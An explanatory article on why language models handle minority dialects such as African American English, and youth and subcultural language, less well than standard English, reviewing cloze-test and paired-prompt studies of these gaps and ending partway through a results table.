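# Whose language do language models learn? Bias toward dominant groups, and trials of adding youth and subcultural text

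## How a language model comes to favour some people's language

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible word is at a given point in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models, as does much of the software that translates, summarises or sorts writing. Developers build the models from very large collections of text. These collections contain a lot of writing from some groups and very little from others, so the models tend to handle some groups' language better. Minority dialects, young people's language and the vocabulary of subcultures are among the kinds of language that models can handle less well. One proposed remedy is to add more of these groups' writing to the text from which models learn.

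### Learning from a corpus

The simplest language models work by counting. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook on language processing, gives the example of a corpus (a collection of text) of a million words in which the word "Chinese" occurs 400 times. The estimated probability of "Chinese" is 400 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0004.

A model that counts pairs of words takes some context into account. The textbook uses 9,332 questions that people asked an old computer system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "want" occurs 927 times in them and is followed by "to" 608 times, so the model gives "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want". "Chinese" follows "want" six times and "English" once. The model therefore rates "Chinese" six times as likely as "English" after "want", because more of the system's users were looking for Chinese food, not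 because of grammar.

In a model built from counts of word pairs, a pair that never occurs in the corpus gets a probability of zero, even if it is good English. A corpus might contain "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". Modellers move a little probability from frequent pairs to unseen ones, but an unseen pair still gets a very low probability. Counts alone cannot distinguish a form that nobody uses from one whose users are missing from the corpus.

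Modern large language models are neural networks, which store a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of a table of counts. They take in thousands of preceding words, whereas the restaurant model takes in one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the training in *Large Language Models*. At each position in the corpus, the network produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The training program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of one token in a given context lowers the total probability of the others.

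Over billions or trillions of training tokens, a language model learns to treat frequent wordings as likely, because each occurrence adjusts its weights in that wording's favour. Neural networks generalise better than models based on word counts, since words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar internal representations. They can also represent any word as a sequence of smaller pieces. But neither advantage supplies a meaning or grammatical pattern for which the corpus contains almost no evidence.

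Some models, BERT being the best known, instead learn to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. This training also pushes them towards the frequent form.

This preference can grow stronger when a model writes. The program picks each word at random according to the probabilities, but developers commonly first lower a setting called temperature, which makes the likeliest words even more likely. In the textbook's example, the most likely word has a probability of 0.44 and the next 0.33. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.59 and 0.32, and at 0.1 they become 0.95 and 0.05. A form that was only somewhat more common in the training text can therefore replace the alternatives almost completely.

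### Varieties of a language

Linguists use "variety" for any recognisable form of a language, from one as broad as English to one as narrow as a single politician's speeches. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) define a variety as a population of texts that share outside circumstances: who produced them, in what situation, and when. A corpus is a sample from such a population, so they argue that every language model is a model of some variety, whether or not its developers know which one.

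A dialect is a variety of a language tied mainly to a region or community, with its own grammar and vocabulary. British speakers, for example, call the trunk of a car the boot, so a model trained only on American text is likely to misread "She put the shopping in the boot."

A sociolect is tied to a social group, which may be a matter of age, race, class or sexuality. In Britain the choice between "napkin" and "serviette" has long hinted at the speaker's class. (Grieve and colleagues use "dialect" for both kinds, since both depend on who is speaking.)

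Register depends on the situation. The same person writes "I regret that I am unable to attend" to an employer and "can't make it, sorry" to a friend.

Slang is informal words and senses used within a group, often for a short time. "Brain rot", meaning worthless online content and the harm it supposedly does, spread among young people on social media before Oxford University Press made it word of the year for 2024. The 2025 choice was "rage bait", as Hardiman (2026) recounts in *Oxford Word of the Year 2026*. By the time a word receives this kind of recognition, it has usually spread beyond the group that coined it, and a corpus from a few years earlier may hardly contain it.

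These categories overlap. A teenager's school essays and group chats may share very little vocabulary, so a developer who wants "youth text" still has to choose a register.

People often confuse dialect with slang, and this confusion has done the most harm to African American English (AAE), the variety that many African Americans use. AAE has grammatical rules, some of which make distinctions that Standard American English (SAE), the variety of US schools, news and official writing, expresses with adverbs. For example, AAE uses "be" to mark habitual actions, so "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, while "Sue singing" or "Sue is singing" means that she is singing now. According to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, a speaker can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" because pools are generally there in one church after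 another. Using "be" this way about one particular pool is wrong, because a pool built into the floor is always in the same place.

Speakers of all ages use AAE. Research in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent boys and young men in inner cities, which may be why the public came to think of the whole variety as street slang. The Linguistic Society of America rejected that description in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The society adopted the resolution after the school board of Oakland, California, decided to take the variety into account in teaching.

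Slang is largely vocabulary, so a list of new words and their meanings would cover much of it. But a model that has seen habitual "be" too rarely may treat it as a mistake for "is" and miss the sentence's meaning, with no unfamiliar word to signal the problem.

A simple language model can predict text very poorly when it was trained on a different variety of the language. Jurafsky and Martin compare models trained on Shakespeare's works with models trained on 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Both produce something like English, but the sentences they generate share almost no phrases, and either model would be nearly useless for predicting the other's text. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about dialect. A developer who wants to process social media posts needs training text with words such as "finna", which marks the immediate future in African American English (AAE).

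### Measuring how well a model fits a text

The usual measure of fit is perplexity, and a two-word text is enough to show how it works. Suppose a model gives the first word a probability of 1/4 and the second a probability of 1/32. The cost of a word in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its probability, so the first word costs 2 bits and the second costs 5. The average is 3.5 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average:

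2^3.5 ≈ 11.3

The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had faced eleven equally likely words at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a synonym that was more common in the training text replaces the second word, and the model gives it a probability of 1/8, that word contributes 3 bits. The average then drops to 2.5 bits and the perplexity to about 5.7, so the less familiar word had doubled it.

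Perplexity scores can be hard to compare between models because perplexity is an average per token, and two models may split the same text into tokens differently. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total number of bits the model needs to encode the text by the text's size in bytes (one byte per letter in plain English), which is the same for every model.

Every kind of text has some unpredictability of its own, and Jurafsky and Martin show that, over a long enough text, no model's perplexity can fall below the level this sets. Banter between friends, for example, may be harder for any model to predict than a weather report. Higher perplexity on one group's writing is therefore weak evidence of neglect by itself. It is stronger evidence when the two texts say the same thing in different varieties of a language, or when the same model is compared before and after training on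 extra text.

Better perplexity usually goes with better results on a task such as translation or answering questions, but it doesn't guarantee them, so the textbook advises checking on the real task where possible.

### Two separate faults

A model can treat a group badly in two ways, both commonly called "bias". In a performance gap, the model predicts less well, or does some task less accurately, with one group's language than with another's. In stereotyping, it links a group, or the group's way of writing, with negative traits. Grieve and colleagues trace performance gaps mainly to whose texts got into the corpus, and stereotyping to the associations between words in those texts.

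A model can interpret a dialect correctly and still stereotype its speakers, or misinterpret it without stereotyping them. A model might correctly read "Sue be singing" as meaning that Sue sings habitually, yet describe the writer as poorly educated. Avoiding one fault is therefore no evidence of avoiding the other, and a trial that measures only perplexity doesn't test for stereotyping.

Grieve and colleagues expect a more representative corpus to reduce both the performance gap and stereotyping. They argue that it would narrow the performance gap because a model predicts best the kind of text it was trained on. On stereotyping, they argue that some groups are portrayed badly because other people write most of the text about them, and that more text by the groups themselves would add their own view. This second argument is less secure, partly because, as they concede, a perfectly balanced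 sample of English would still include racist text that a model could reproduce.

### Where developers can add or reweight text

Training has several stages, and a developer can change the mix of language at any of five points.

1. Choice of sources. Most training text comes from automatic copies of the public web, with books, Wikipedia, computer code and other collections on top. According to Jurafsky and Martin, authors in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it. A developer can seek out other sources, such as forums or chat archives.
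2. Filtering. A quality filter is a program that scores web text so that developers can keep the high-scoring documents and drop the rest. Developers often train the filter to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia or books. Changing the filter lets in more of a group's writing without anyone having to collect it.
3. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the huge corpus that is left. Here a developer can reweight a source by showing it to the model more or less often than its size would dictate. Grieve and colleagues suggest extra weight for the varieties of disadvantaged groups. Running this stage afresh is very expensive for a large model.
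4. Continued pretraining. The developer takes a finished model and carries on with the same prediction exercise on a smaller, chosen corpus, as if the new text had stood at the end of the old. This needs no labels or answers, only text.
5. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task or behaviour: posts with the correct label attached, say, or instructions with good responses. Chatbots go through a version of this, and then through a further round in which the model learns from people's choices between two possible replies.

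Usage of the terms "continued pretraining" and "fine-tuning" varies. Jurafsky and Martin count continued pretraining as a form of fine-tuning, but the two need different material. Continued pretraining can use a community's writing unchanged, while fine-tuning normally requires someone to prepare examples.

Both often rely on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The developer keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains only a pair of narrow matrices, whose product is added to a layer's weights. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, this reduced the number of values to train about 10,000-fold. A university group can afford to use the method on smaller models.

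The theory gives some reason for optimism about adding text. Grieve and colleagues put the diversity of language varieties in a corpus ahead of its size, and point out that training a model repeatedly on the same data does not keep improving it. Where no text exists for a given dialect in a given register, they think a developer could combine other text in that dialect with other text in that register. These arguments come from linguistics, without experiments. Trials have to settle whether adding text from under-represented groups narrows the gap, and whether it matters which text is added.

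## The 2021 fill-in-the-gap test: whose word choices do models share?

Developers who want to add text from neglected groups need to know which groups those are. In *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made what they believed was the first attempt to measure whose language the models reflect. They took sentences with the last word missing and compared the words supplied by people from 16 social groups with the words 17 language models rated most likely. The models are from the generation of BERT and GPT-2 (GPT-3's predecessor), so the results are a historical starting point, not a description of current chatbots. The study covers only the performance gap, not stereotyping.

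### The sentences and the people who completed them

Psychologists call this exercise a cloze test. Peelle, Miller and colleagues had already published the sentences and the human answers in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (2020). They study how listeners use context to recognise speech, and they needed sentences whose last words ranged from obvious to hard to guess. They wrote sentences of eight to ten words and recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, paying them $0.75 for each list of 50 sentences. They asked participants for "the first word that comes to mind, not the most interesting response".

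Of the 309 participants, Peelle and colleagues kept 303, all native English speakers aged 21 to 72 living in the United States. Zhang and colleagues count 307 participants, so their analysis apparently includes some of the six non-native speakers Peelle's team excluded.

Zhang and colleagues split the participants in two by gender, age (under 38, or 38 and over), education (under 16 years, or 16 or more, which in the United States usually means a bachelor's degree) and race (white or non-white). Combining the four splits gives 16 groups. They chose the age and education cutoffs to make the halves about equal, but the split by race was uneven, with 256 white participants and 47 non-white.

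Participants saw about 1,049 of the 3,085 sentences on average. The sentences drew an average of 35 different answers each, but in 40% of them more than half of the people wrote the same word.

### Precision at 1

Zhang and colleagues' main measure, precision at 1, checks a model's first choice against a group's answers. For one sentence, let W be the list of the group's most frequent answers, and let c₁ be the word to which the model gives the highest probability. Then:

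P@1 = 1 if c₁ is in W, and 0 if it is not

A model's score for a group is the average over the sentences, as a percentage.

One of the sentences is "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___." Half of the people wrote "cry", 11% wrote "complain" and 8% wrote "leave". Smaller numbers chose "squirm", "pout", "fidget", "yell", "pace" and "argue". The model's first choice was "run" (12% probability), followed by "bark" (8%), then "pace" and "cry" (7% each). The model scores 0 because "run" is not among the nine human answers that the paper lists. It would have scored 1 if its first choice had been "cry", or "pace", which only 3% of the people wrote.

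Groups can score differently when their lists differ. If the model's first choice had been "pace", and "pace" was on one group's list but not another's, the guess would have scored 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Over thousands of sentences, many of these differences cancel out, and the gap between the groups is what remains.

A score of 0 does not mean that the model misread the sentence, because "run" is a good ending that few people would think of. Precision at 1 also ignores near misses. The model rated "cry" only five percentage points less likely than "run". Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of a group's answers go on its list. The nine printed words cover 93% of the answers to the sentence about Cal, so a longer list might have included "run". The researchers also report mean reciprocal rank, but its printed formula is unclear, so the figures below are for precision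 at 1 unless the text says otherwise.

### Which groups the models matched

RoBERTa large, a BERT-type model with 355 million weights, did best overall. Averaged over the 16 groups, its first choice was on the group's list for 61.9% of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the gap between each model's highest and lowest group scores. It was smallest for GPT-2 XL, at 3.6 points, and largest for the small version of ELECTRA, at 10.0 points. For 14 of the 17 models it was between 4.6 and 6.7 points. A five-point gap means that the model's first guess matches the highest-scoring group about one more time in every 20 sentences than it matches the lowest-scoring group.

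The lowest-ranked groups were much the same across models. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 16 groups for each model and averaged the ranks. The averages ran from 3.1 for the best-matched group to 13.8 for the worst, whereas random ordering would have put every group close to 8.5. They conclude that the models "systematically disfavor young non-white male speakers", and they include older white speakers among the other groups whose word choices the models match poorly.

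The models' word choices most closely matched those of white men under 40 with shorter educations, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence favours white men under 40* (2021), a summary for the general public. Søgaard, the paper's senior author and a professor at the university, made an educated guess that this is because these men have contributed the most to the social media and Wikipedia text that models learn from. The study did not test that explanation, since it did not examine any training text.

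The summary also put the disadvantage of young non-white men at "up to one in ten" predictions, which it called significantly worse. That figure matches the 10.0-point gap of ELECTRA small, the most extreme of the 17 models. ELECTRA small is also an odd model to generalise from. ELECTRA has a generator, which proposes words for the gaps, and a second network, which learns to detect the proposed words. Zhang and colleagues tested the generator, which has only 14 million weights. They report no significance test for the gaps between groups.

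### How much 47 people can show

The study's weakest point is its small number of non-white participants. Zhang and colleagues list the size of every group, and the eight smallest have 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 9, 10 and 11 members. These add up to 47, the total number of non-white participants. Any other eight groups would add up to more, so these must be the non-white ones. Two of them are groups of young men, one for each level of education, so the finding about the worst-served people in the study rests on at most 21 men, and possibly far fewer.

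A group this small has answers for only some of the sentences, because an average participant saw about a third of them. In a group of two average participants who picked their lists independently, about four sentences in nine would have no answer (2/3 × 2/3), and most of the rest would have only one. A single answer is a poor estimate of what a group tends to write. The white groups, with 19 to 51 members, have this problem much less.

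Before testing any model, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each participant agreed with the overall majority vote, and averaged the results by group. The eight white groups all fall between 64.4% and 68.6%. The non-white groups range from 58.1% to 75.4%, and include both the group that agreed with the majority most often and the four that agreed least often. One would expect such a spread from very small samples.

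The group of three has the lowest average agreement of all 16 groups, 58.1%, because of one person. Its highest member scored 69.3% and its lowest 37.0%, so the remaining member must have scored about 68%. The two higher scorers agreed with the majority slightly more often than the typical white participant did. Scores also vary widely within the bigger groups. In one group of 20 they run from 34.3% to 81.0%, a far wider range than any gap between groups in the model results.

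Some real difference may remain. Weighted by group size, average agreement is 66.4% for the white participants and 63.6% for the non-white ones. But white participants cast about five sixths of the votes that make up the majority, so some of that difference is built into the comparison. A model that had simply learned the most common answer to each sentence would also score lower on any group that departs from the majority. That would still be a performance gap that disadvantages the group, but it would not show that the model had seen too little of the group's writing, since people who choose rarer words are harder for any model to predict.

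The agreement among the 17 models is weaker evidence than it seems. All of them were tested on the same answers from the same people, so if a few members of a small group happened to write unusual words, every model would score badly on that group. Even so, the models did not agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues compare the models' rankings of the groups with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The second-largest GPT-2 had a tau of only 0.1 with each of the other three GPT-2 sizes, although all four were trained on the same text.

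### What "young" means here

The study's "young" participants were aged 21 to 37, so it contains no evidence about teenagers. Its results also don't show that models lack text from young people in general, because models matched the word choices of one young group best and another worst. If the pattern is real, it depends on age combined with race and gender. Adding more text from young people in general might mostly add text from young white men, whom the models already matched.

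The test could hardly have picked up slang or dialect. Peelle and colleagues wrote the sentences in Standard American English (SAE), and participants supplied one word at the end. The team then merged variant spellings, plurals and tenses by hand where they judged it appropriate, and Zhang and colleagues dropped answers of more than one word. Someone who uses habitual "be" in conversation had no opportunity to use it here. Differences in vocabulary could still show up, but the wording of the sentences limits them. In *Completion norms collected from younger and older adults for 198 sentence contexts*, Hamberger, Friedman and Rosen (1996) found that younger and older adults wrote very similar words when a sentence strongly suggested one particular ending.

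Zhang and colleagues chose this method over testing known features of a dialect, such as "dis" for "this". They argue that tests of known features are easier to interpret but cover only a small part of how groups differ, whereas the fill-in-the-gap test can detect differences that nobody has listed in advance. However, the fill-in-the-gap test doesn't show which words or constructions caused a difference between groups.

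### Does the gap grow with model size?

Søgaard explained in the University of Copenhagen summary, under the heading "If we do nothing, the problem will grow", that larger models of the most prevalent type seemed to be more biased, for reasons the researchers did not know. He proposed changing the training algorithm so that it gives more care to text from a balanced population. The paper's findings are more mixed, since according to its abstract, larger models narrow some of the gaps, "with the exception of BERT models".

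The scores of the smallest and largest model in each family show where the difference lies:

| Family | Weights (millions) | Gap between best- and worst-served group (points) | Score for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (version that keeps capital letters) | 108 → 334 | 4.9 → 5.7 | 45.7% → 52.5% |
| ALBERT | 11 → 206 | 4.6 → 6.5 | 31.7% → 50.2% |
| RoBERTa | 124 → 355 | 4.9 → 6.7 | 54.3% → 58.4% |
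| ELECTRA | 14 → 51 | 10.0 → 9.0 | 31.6% → 45.2% |
| GPT-2 | 124 → 1,558 | 4.9 → 3.6 | 37.6% → 50.6% |

The abstract and the summary can both be defended if "BERT models" and "the most prevalent type" include ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are modified versions of BERT. But the general claim that the problem grows with size does not follow, because among the GPT-2 models, which predict the next word as today's chatbots do, the gap was smallest in the largest model.

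None of these trends is strong. In the three BERT-type families the gap grew by less than two points, and on mean reciprocal rank BERT's gap shrank slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.2. The GPT-2 trend depends on a single model, since the gaps of the four sizes were 4.9, 4.9, 4.8 and 3.6 points. Shifts of this size could be chance, because so few people represent the worst-served groups. The range of sizes was also narrow by later standards. Outside researchers did not have the access to GPT-3 that this test required, and GPT-2 XL has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights.

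The table's last column matters because fairness can be defined in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues call a model fair when its scores for different groups are close together. By that definition, a model that serves every group equally badly is fairer than one that serves every group well but some better than others. In every family, though, the largest model scored higher for its worst-served group than the smallest model did. From the smallest ALBERT model to the largest, that score rose by 18.5 points while the gap between groups widened by 1.9. Someone in the worst-served group would have good reason to prefer the larger model, even though it was less fair by the paper's definition.

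Later work has not found that size closes the gap. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited 744 people in six equal groups of younger and older Black, Latino and white participants. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered common-sense questions, and marked the words that justified their answers. The researchers then used two methods to estimate which words most influenced the decisions of 16 models, and measured how much these overlapped with the words each group had marked. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the gap in overlap between groups was unrelated to model size.

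That study had 124 people in each group, so its results for minority participants are much more reliable than those of 2021. But it tested the reasons behind a label rather than word choices, and the researchers had first fine-tuned each model for the task. The models agreed best with older or white participants, mostly on the sentiment tasks, with no large differences on the common-sense questions. Jakobsen and colleagues say this is consistent with the 2021 result, which they describe as favouring older white participants. Yet the 2021 paper lists older white speakers among the groups the models served poorly, and Søgaard worked on both papers. Since the two studies found opposite effects of age, neither is a good basis for deciding whether to collect text from the young or the old.

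Evidence from geography is similar. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, measured perplexity on English tweets from the areas around 927 airports. They built more than 86,000 samples from 130 countries, each containing one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "home", "money" and "day", to keep the topics comparable.

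The models fitted tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom well and those from South and Southeast Asia badly. This pattern barely changed with model size. Across three sizes of OPT, a family of models from Facebook, the scores for different places had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. But Dunn and colleagues rescaled the scores within each model, so a gap that narrowed evenly everywhere would not show up. The same places stay behind in larger models, but they could be less far behind.

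### The test in four languages

Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, repeated the idea in English, Spanish, German and French. They took 100 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, available in all four languages, and removed the same word from each version. In each language, 60 people filled in ten gaps each. They included 15 native-speaking men, 15 native-speaking women, 15 non-native men and 15 non-native women.

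The researchers tested three multilingual models: mBERT, XLM-R and mT5. They measured disparity as the standard deviation of the four groups' precision at 1, and it was largest in German for all three models. XLM-R had a disparity of 4.4 points in German, 1.8 in English and 0.8 in Spanish. In German its first choice matched native women 24.0% of the time and non-native women 13.1%. In English the order reversed, and non-native women scored highest of the four groups, at 20.0%. Developers therefore cannot assume that a gap measured in English holds in other languages.

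The sample is again small. Fifteen people with ten sentences each give about 150 answers, so a difference of three points is only four or five answers. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard recorded age but analysed only gender and native language, so the study does not show whether models match younger or older people better.

### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2021 comparison by demographic group on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is Jacobs and Grobol (2026), *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, which used the same 3,085 sentences to test Pythia, a set of models trained on the same text, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Larger models generally matched the human answers better, but even the best gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three quarters of the people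 had written. Jacobs and Grobol pooled all the answers, so their results cannot show whether the improvement reached every group.

Another study of the same answers, *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), compared them with the probabilities from three language models, including GPT-2, and found less agreement on words the models rated as unlikely. If members of a minority group choose such words more often, that could explain the 2021 gap, but this study does not divide the participants by group either.

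*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) does examine race and gender, but in a different task. Three models with three to eight billion weights summarised life-story interviews. The summaries overlapped in wording with the interviews to a similar degree for all groups, but their similarity in meaning varied. The smallest model's summaries were closer in meaning to the interviews of white men than to those of Black men and women, and Qwen-7B's were least close for Black men. Summaries of white women's interviews often scored as low as those of Black men and women, which a preference for Standard American English would not by itself explain.

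## The same question or text, rewritten in a minority dialect

The fill-in-the-gap sentences of 2021 were all in Standard American English (SAE), so they could not show how a model handles another grammar. Researchers can test this with a paired design, in which they rewrite a text in another dialect without changing its meaning, give both versions to a model and compare the results. Topic and difficulty stay the same within each pair, so a consistent difference should come from the dialect. The comparison measures a performance gap if the text is a question with a known answer, and stereotyping if the researchers ask the model what the writer is like.

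Pairs also make small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in both SAE and African American English (AAE). It gets 90 right only in SAE and 40 right only in AAE, so the gap is 5 points. McNemar's test, the usual choice for such data, ignores the questions whose result did not change and asks whether chance could produce a 90–40 split:

(90 − 40)² / (90 + 40) ≈ 19.2

If dialect made no difference, a value above 3.84 would turn up only about one time in 20, so this gap is very unlikely to be luck. The 40 matters as much as the 90 because any change of wording makes a model gain some right answers and lose others, and counting only the losses overstates the gap.

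### Questions converted by rule

A program can produce the second version automatically. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used one called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammar rules from a linguistic atlas. For AAE, it turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". They converted questions from three standard tests into six varieties of English and left the answer options unchanged. The tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects, from accounting to religion).

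The models were Gemma 2B from Google, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All three were small or cheap models even in 2025. On BoolQ they scored as follows:

| Variety | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.3% | 85.4% | 87.7% |
| Chicano | 72.0% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Appalachian | 70.9% | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| Southern | 69.2% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
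| African American | 67.7% | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Indian | 68.1% | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| Singaporean | 66.5% | 79.8% | 84.6% |

The losses are mostly between one and five points, and every model does worst on Singaporean English. SciQ was too easy to reveal much, since GPT-4o-mini scored 97.7% in SAE and 96.1% in its worst variety.

On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's largest loss was in Chicano English, from 71.5% to 65.4%, even though the Chicano rules change fewer questions than any other set. The loss probably looks so large because the two scores cover different questions. The SAE score is an average over 11,672 questions, and the Chicano score is an average over the 6,772 that the rules altered. Pan and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini kept 95.2% of the answers it had got right in SAE. Even if it gained no new right answers, its SAE score on the altered questions was at most 65.4 / 0.952, or 68.7%.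 The true gap was therefore at most 3.3 points, about half the published 6.1.

The abstract's figure of "up to a 20% reduction in accuracy" also needs care, because it comes from a second calculation that covers only the questions a model had answered correctly in SAE. On this measure, Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points on MMLU in Singaporean English. Yet its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both versions, because it gained about as many right answers as it lost. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of Gemma's right answers were lucky guesses, and rewording the questions changed which guesses were right. Although Pan and colleagues restricted the calculation to isolate questions that a model can answer in SAE but not in dialect, for a model this weak it mostly measures how unstable the answers are.

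They then applied the grammar rules one at a time. Three features stood out:

- Existential "it", as in "It's a store on the corner" for "There's a store on the corner".
- Zero copula, the dropping of "is" or "are", as in "She always studying".
- "Y'all" for "you".

On the questions where each rule could apply, that rule alone caused at least 45% of the accuracy loss seen when the program applied all of a dialect's rules. For AAE, Appalachian and Southern English, the share was 64–85%. The shares overlap because a question that a model gets wrong after one change is often one it would get wrong after another. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, while moving a phrase such as "in the morning" to the front of the sentence lowered it for every model. Nine of the 20 rules with a significant effect belong to more than one dialect, so Pan and colleagues suggest that training on a few constructions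 could help several groups at once.

### Questions rewritten by speakers

Rule-based rewriting changes only the features that someone has written a rule for. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) instead hired 13 AAE speakers to create ReDial, a test made of paired prompts. The speakers rewrote 1,216 prompts from seven existing tests so that each sounded natural to them but kept every number and condition. People with a computing background handled the programming tasks. Another AAE speaker checked each version for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing, with GPT-4o as an extra check.

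The prompts covered programming, mathematics, logic and planning. In the planning task, the model reads a list of steps, some of which can run at the same time, and works out the shortest total time. Each answer either passed or failed.

Averaged over all the models, 59.7% of answers passed in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. The drop was significant for every model except the small Llama 3 8B, whose pass rate was 48.9% in SAE and 48.0% in AAE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. The smallest significant drop was from 89.2% to 86.6%, for o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

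Most of GPT-4o's drop from 83.2% to 71.6%, which looks the most alarming, came from one task. Its pass rate on the 240 planning prompts fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, which is about 113 extra failures and accounts for 9.3 of the 11.6 points. When Lin and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4o passed 66.2% of the AAE planning prompts, and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. A user who did not add that instruction would have had the worse result.

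Asking the models to restate the question in Standard English before answering helped too, but AAE prompts with this step still did worse than SAE prompts without it. The step also lengthened the responses, a burden that would fall on AAE speakers.

### Why speakers' versions cost more

Lin and colleagues also used rules to convert the same SAE prompts to AAE. Accuracy fell further as they added more AAE features, but even the version with the most features lowered accuracy less than the speakers' rewriting did. The questions and models were the same, so the difference must come from how the prompts were written.

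Part of the reason is that speakers changed phrases as well as grammar. For example, an SAE instruction to encode an answer in some format became "wrap it up" in AAE. When Lin and colleagues searched for the word pieces that best distinguish the two sets of prompts, "up" ranked near the top, along with "gon" and "gotta". The frequency of these pieces predicted GPT-4o's losses better (a correlation of −0.32) than a count of 12 textbook features of AAE (−0.26). Both correlations are modest, so most of the variation has other causes.

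Speakers also rephrased instructions in ways that affected tasks with strict requirements. One version used the wording "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the name, and GPT-4o treated this as a general remark rather than an instruction about what to name the function.

A rule-based test can also err in the other direction. Multi-VALUE deliberately overuses rare constructions, and many speakers use "y'all" only for more than one person, so a program that inserts it wherever "you" appears may produce questions that hardly anyone would write. A model's failure on such a question is weak evidence of how well it serves real people. Rule-based conversion is better for finding which construction causes trouble, because it changes only one thing at a time. Versions written by speakers give a better estimate of what a user would experience, provided they keep the original meaning.

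### Do the pairs match?

The original meaning may not always have survived the rewriting. A rewriter who leaves a quantity vague can make a solvable problem ambiguous for anyone. Some of the model errors that Lin and colleagues list involve phrases such as "half as much as he be runnin'", and it is hard to tell whether the model or the wording was at fault. One person rewrote each prompt and one AAE speaker checked it, which is a weaker test than asking AAE speakers to solve both versions. Pan and colleagues concede that people might also do worse on some dialect questions, for instance where a double negative could be read either way.

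For *The Dialect Tax* (2026), Elle Yang of the University of Oxford rebuilt ReDial to remove some of these problems. Yang deleted duplicates, turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions and repaired faulty text, such as a prompt that asked for a number in "the newman conway python_function" instead of "sequence". The gap between SAE and AAE remained in every model Yang tested.

Unfamiliar text does not seem to be the only reason models do worse on AAE. AAE prompts were harder to predict: the perplexity of Llama 3.1 70B was 9.4 on the SAE versions and 17.5 on the AAE ones. Lin and colleagues therefore added typos to the SAE prompts until they were even less predictable than the AAE prompts. Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, the larger models in this check, still did worse on AAE than on misspelled SAE of about the same perplexity. Yang's controls gave similar results. AAE versions lowered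 accuracy by 3.09 points, while random spelling errors and machine translation into languages as different as French and Khmer lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points.

Memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between SAE and dialect. ReDial's source questions had been public for years, so their SAE wording could have been in the models' training data, which would give the SAE versions an advantage. But the translation control also removed that wording, and performance fell only slightly.

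Yang checked whether paired texts had the same meaning with a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and scores how close they are. Pairs of tweets in AAE and SAE scored 0.92, and unrelated texts scored 0.41. That rules out gross mismatches in the tweets, but Yang did not report the check for the ReDial prompts, and such a score could easily miss one altered number.

Typos and machine translation both stick closely to the original sentence, whereas a person rewriting a question rephrases it. Part of ReDial's gap could therefore come from loose rephrasing, which might cause losses in any dialect. Testing this would require SAE speakers to freely reword the same questions, a comparison no one has yet run. Rephrasing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Pan and colleagues found losses from grammar rules alone.

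### Newer models

Yang's tests included GPT-5.5 and its smaller version, the newest models with published results on paired questions. The table compares their results with some from 2024. All the models reasoned step by step. The last column gives the rise in the number of wrong answers when the questions are in AAE.

| Model | Test | SAE | AAE | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ReDial, 2024 | 82.6% | 78.4% | 24% |
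| o1 | ReDial, 2024 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 24% |
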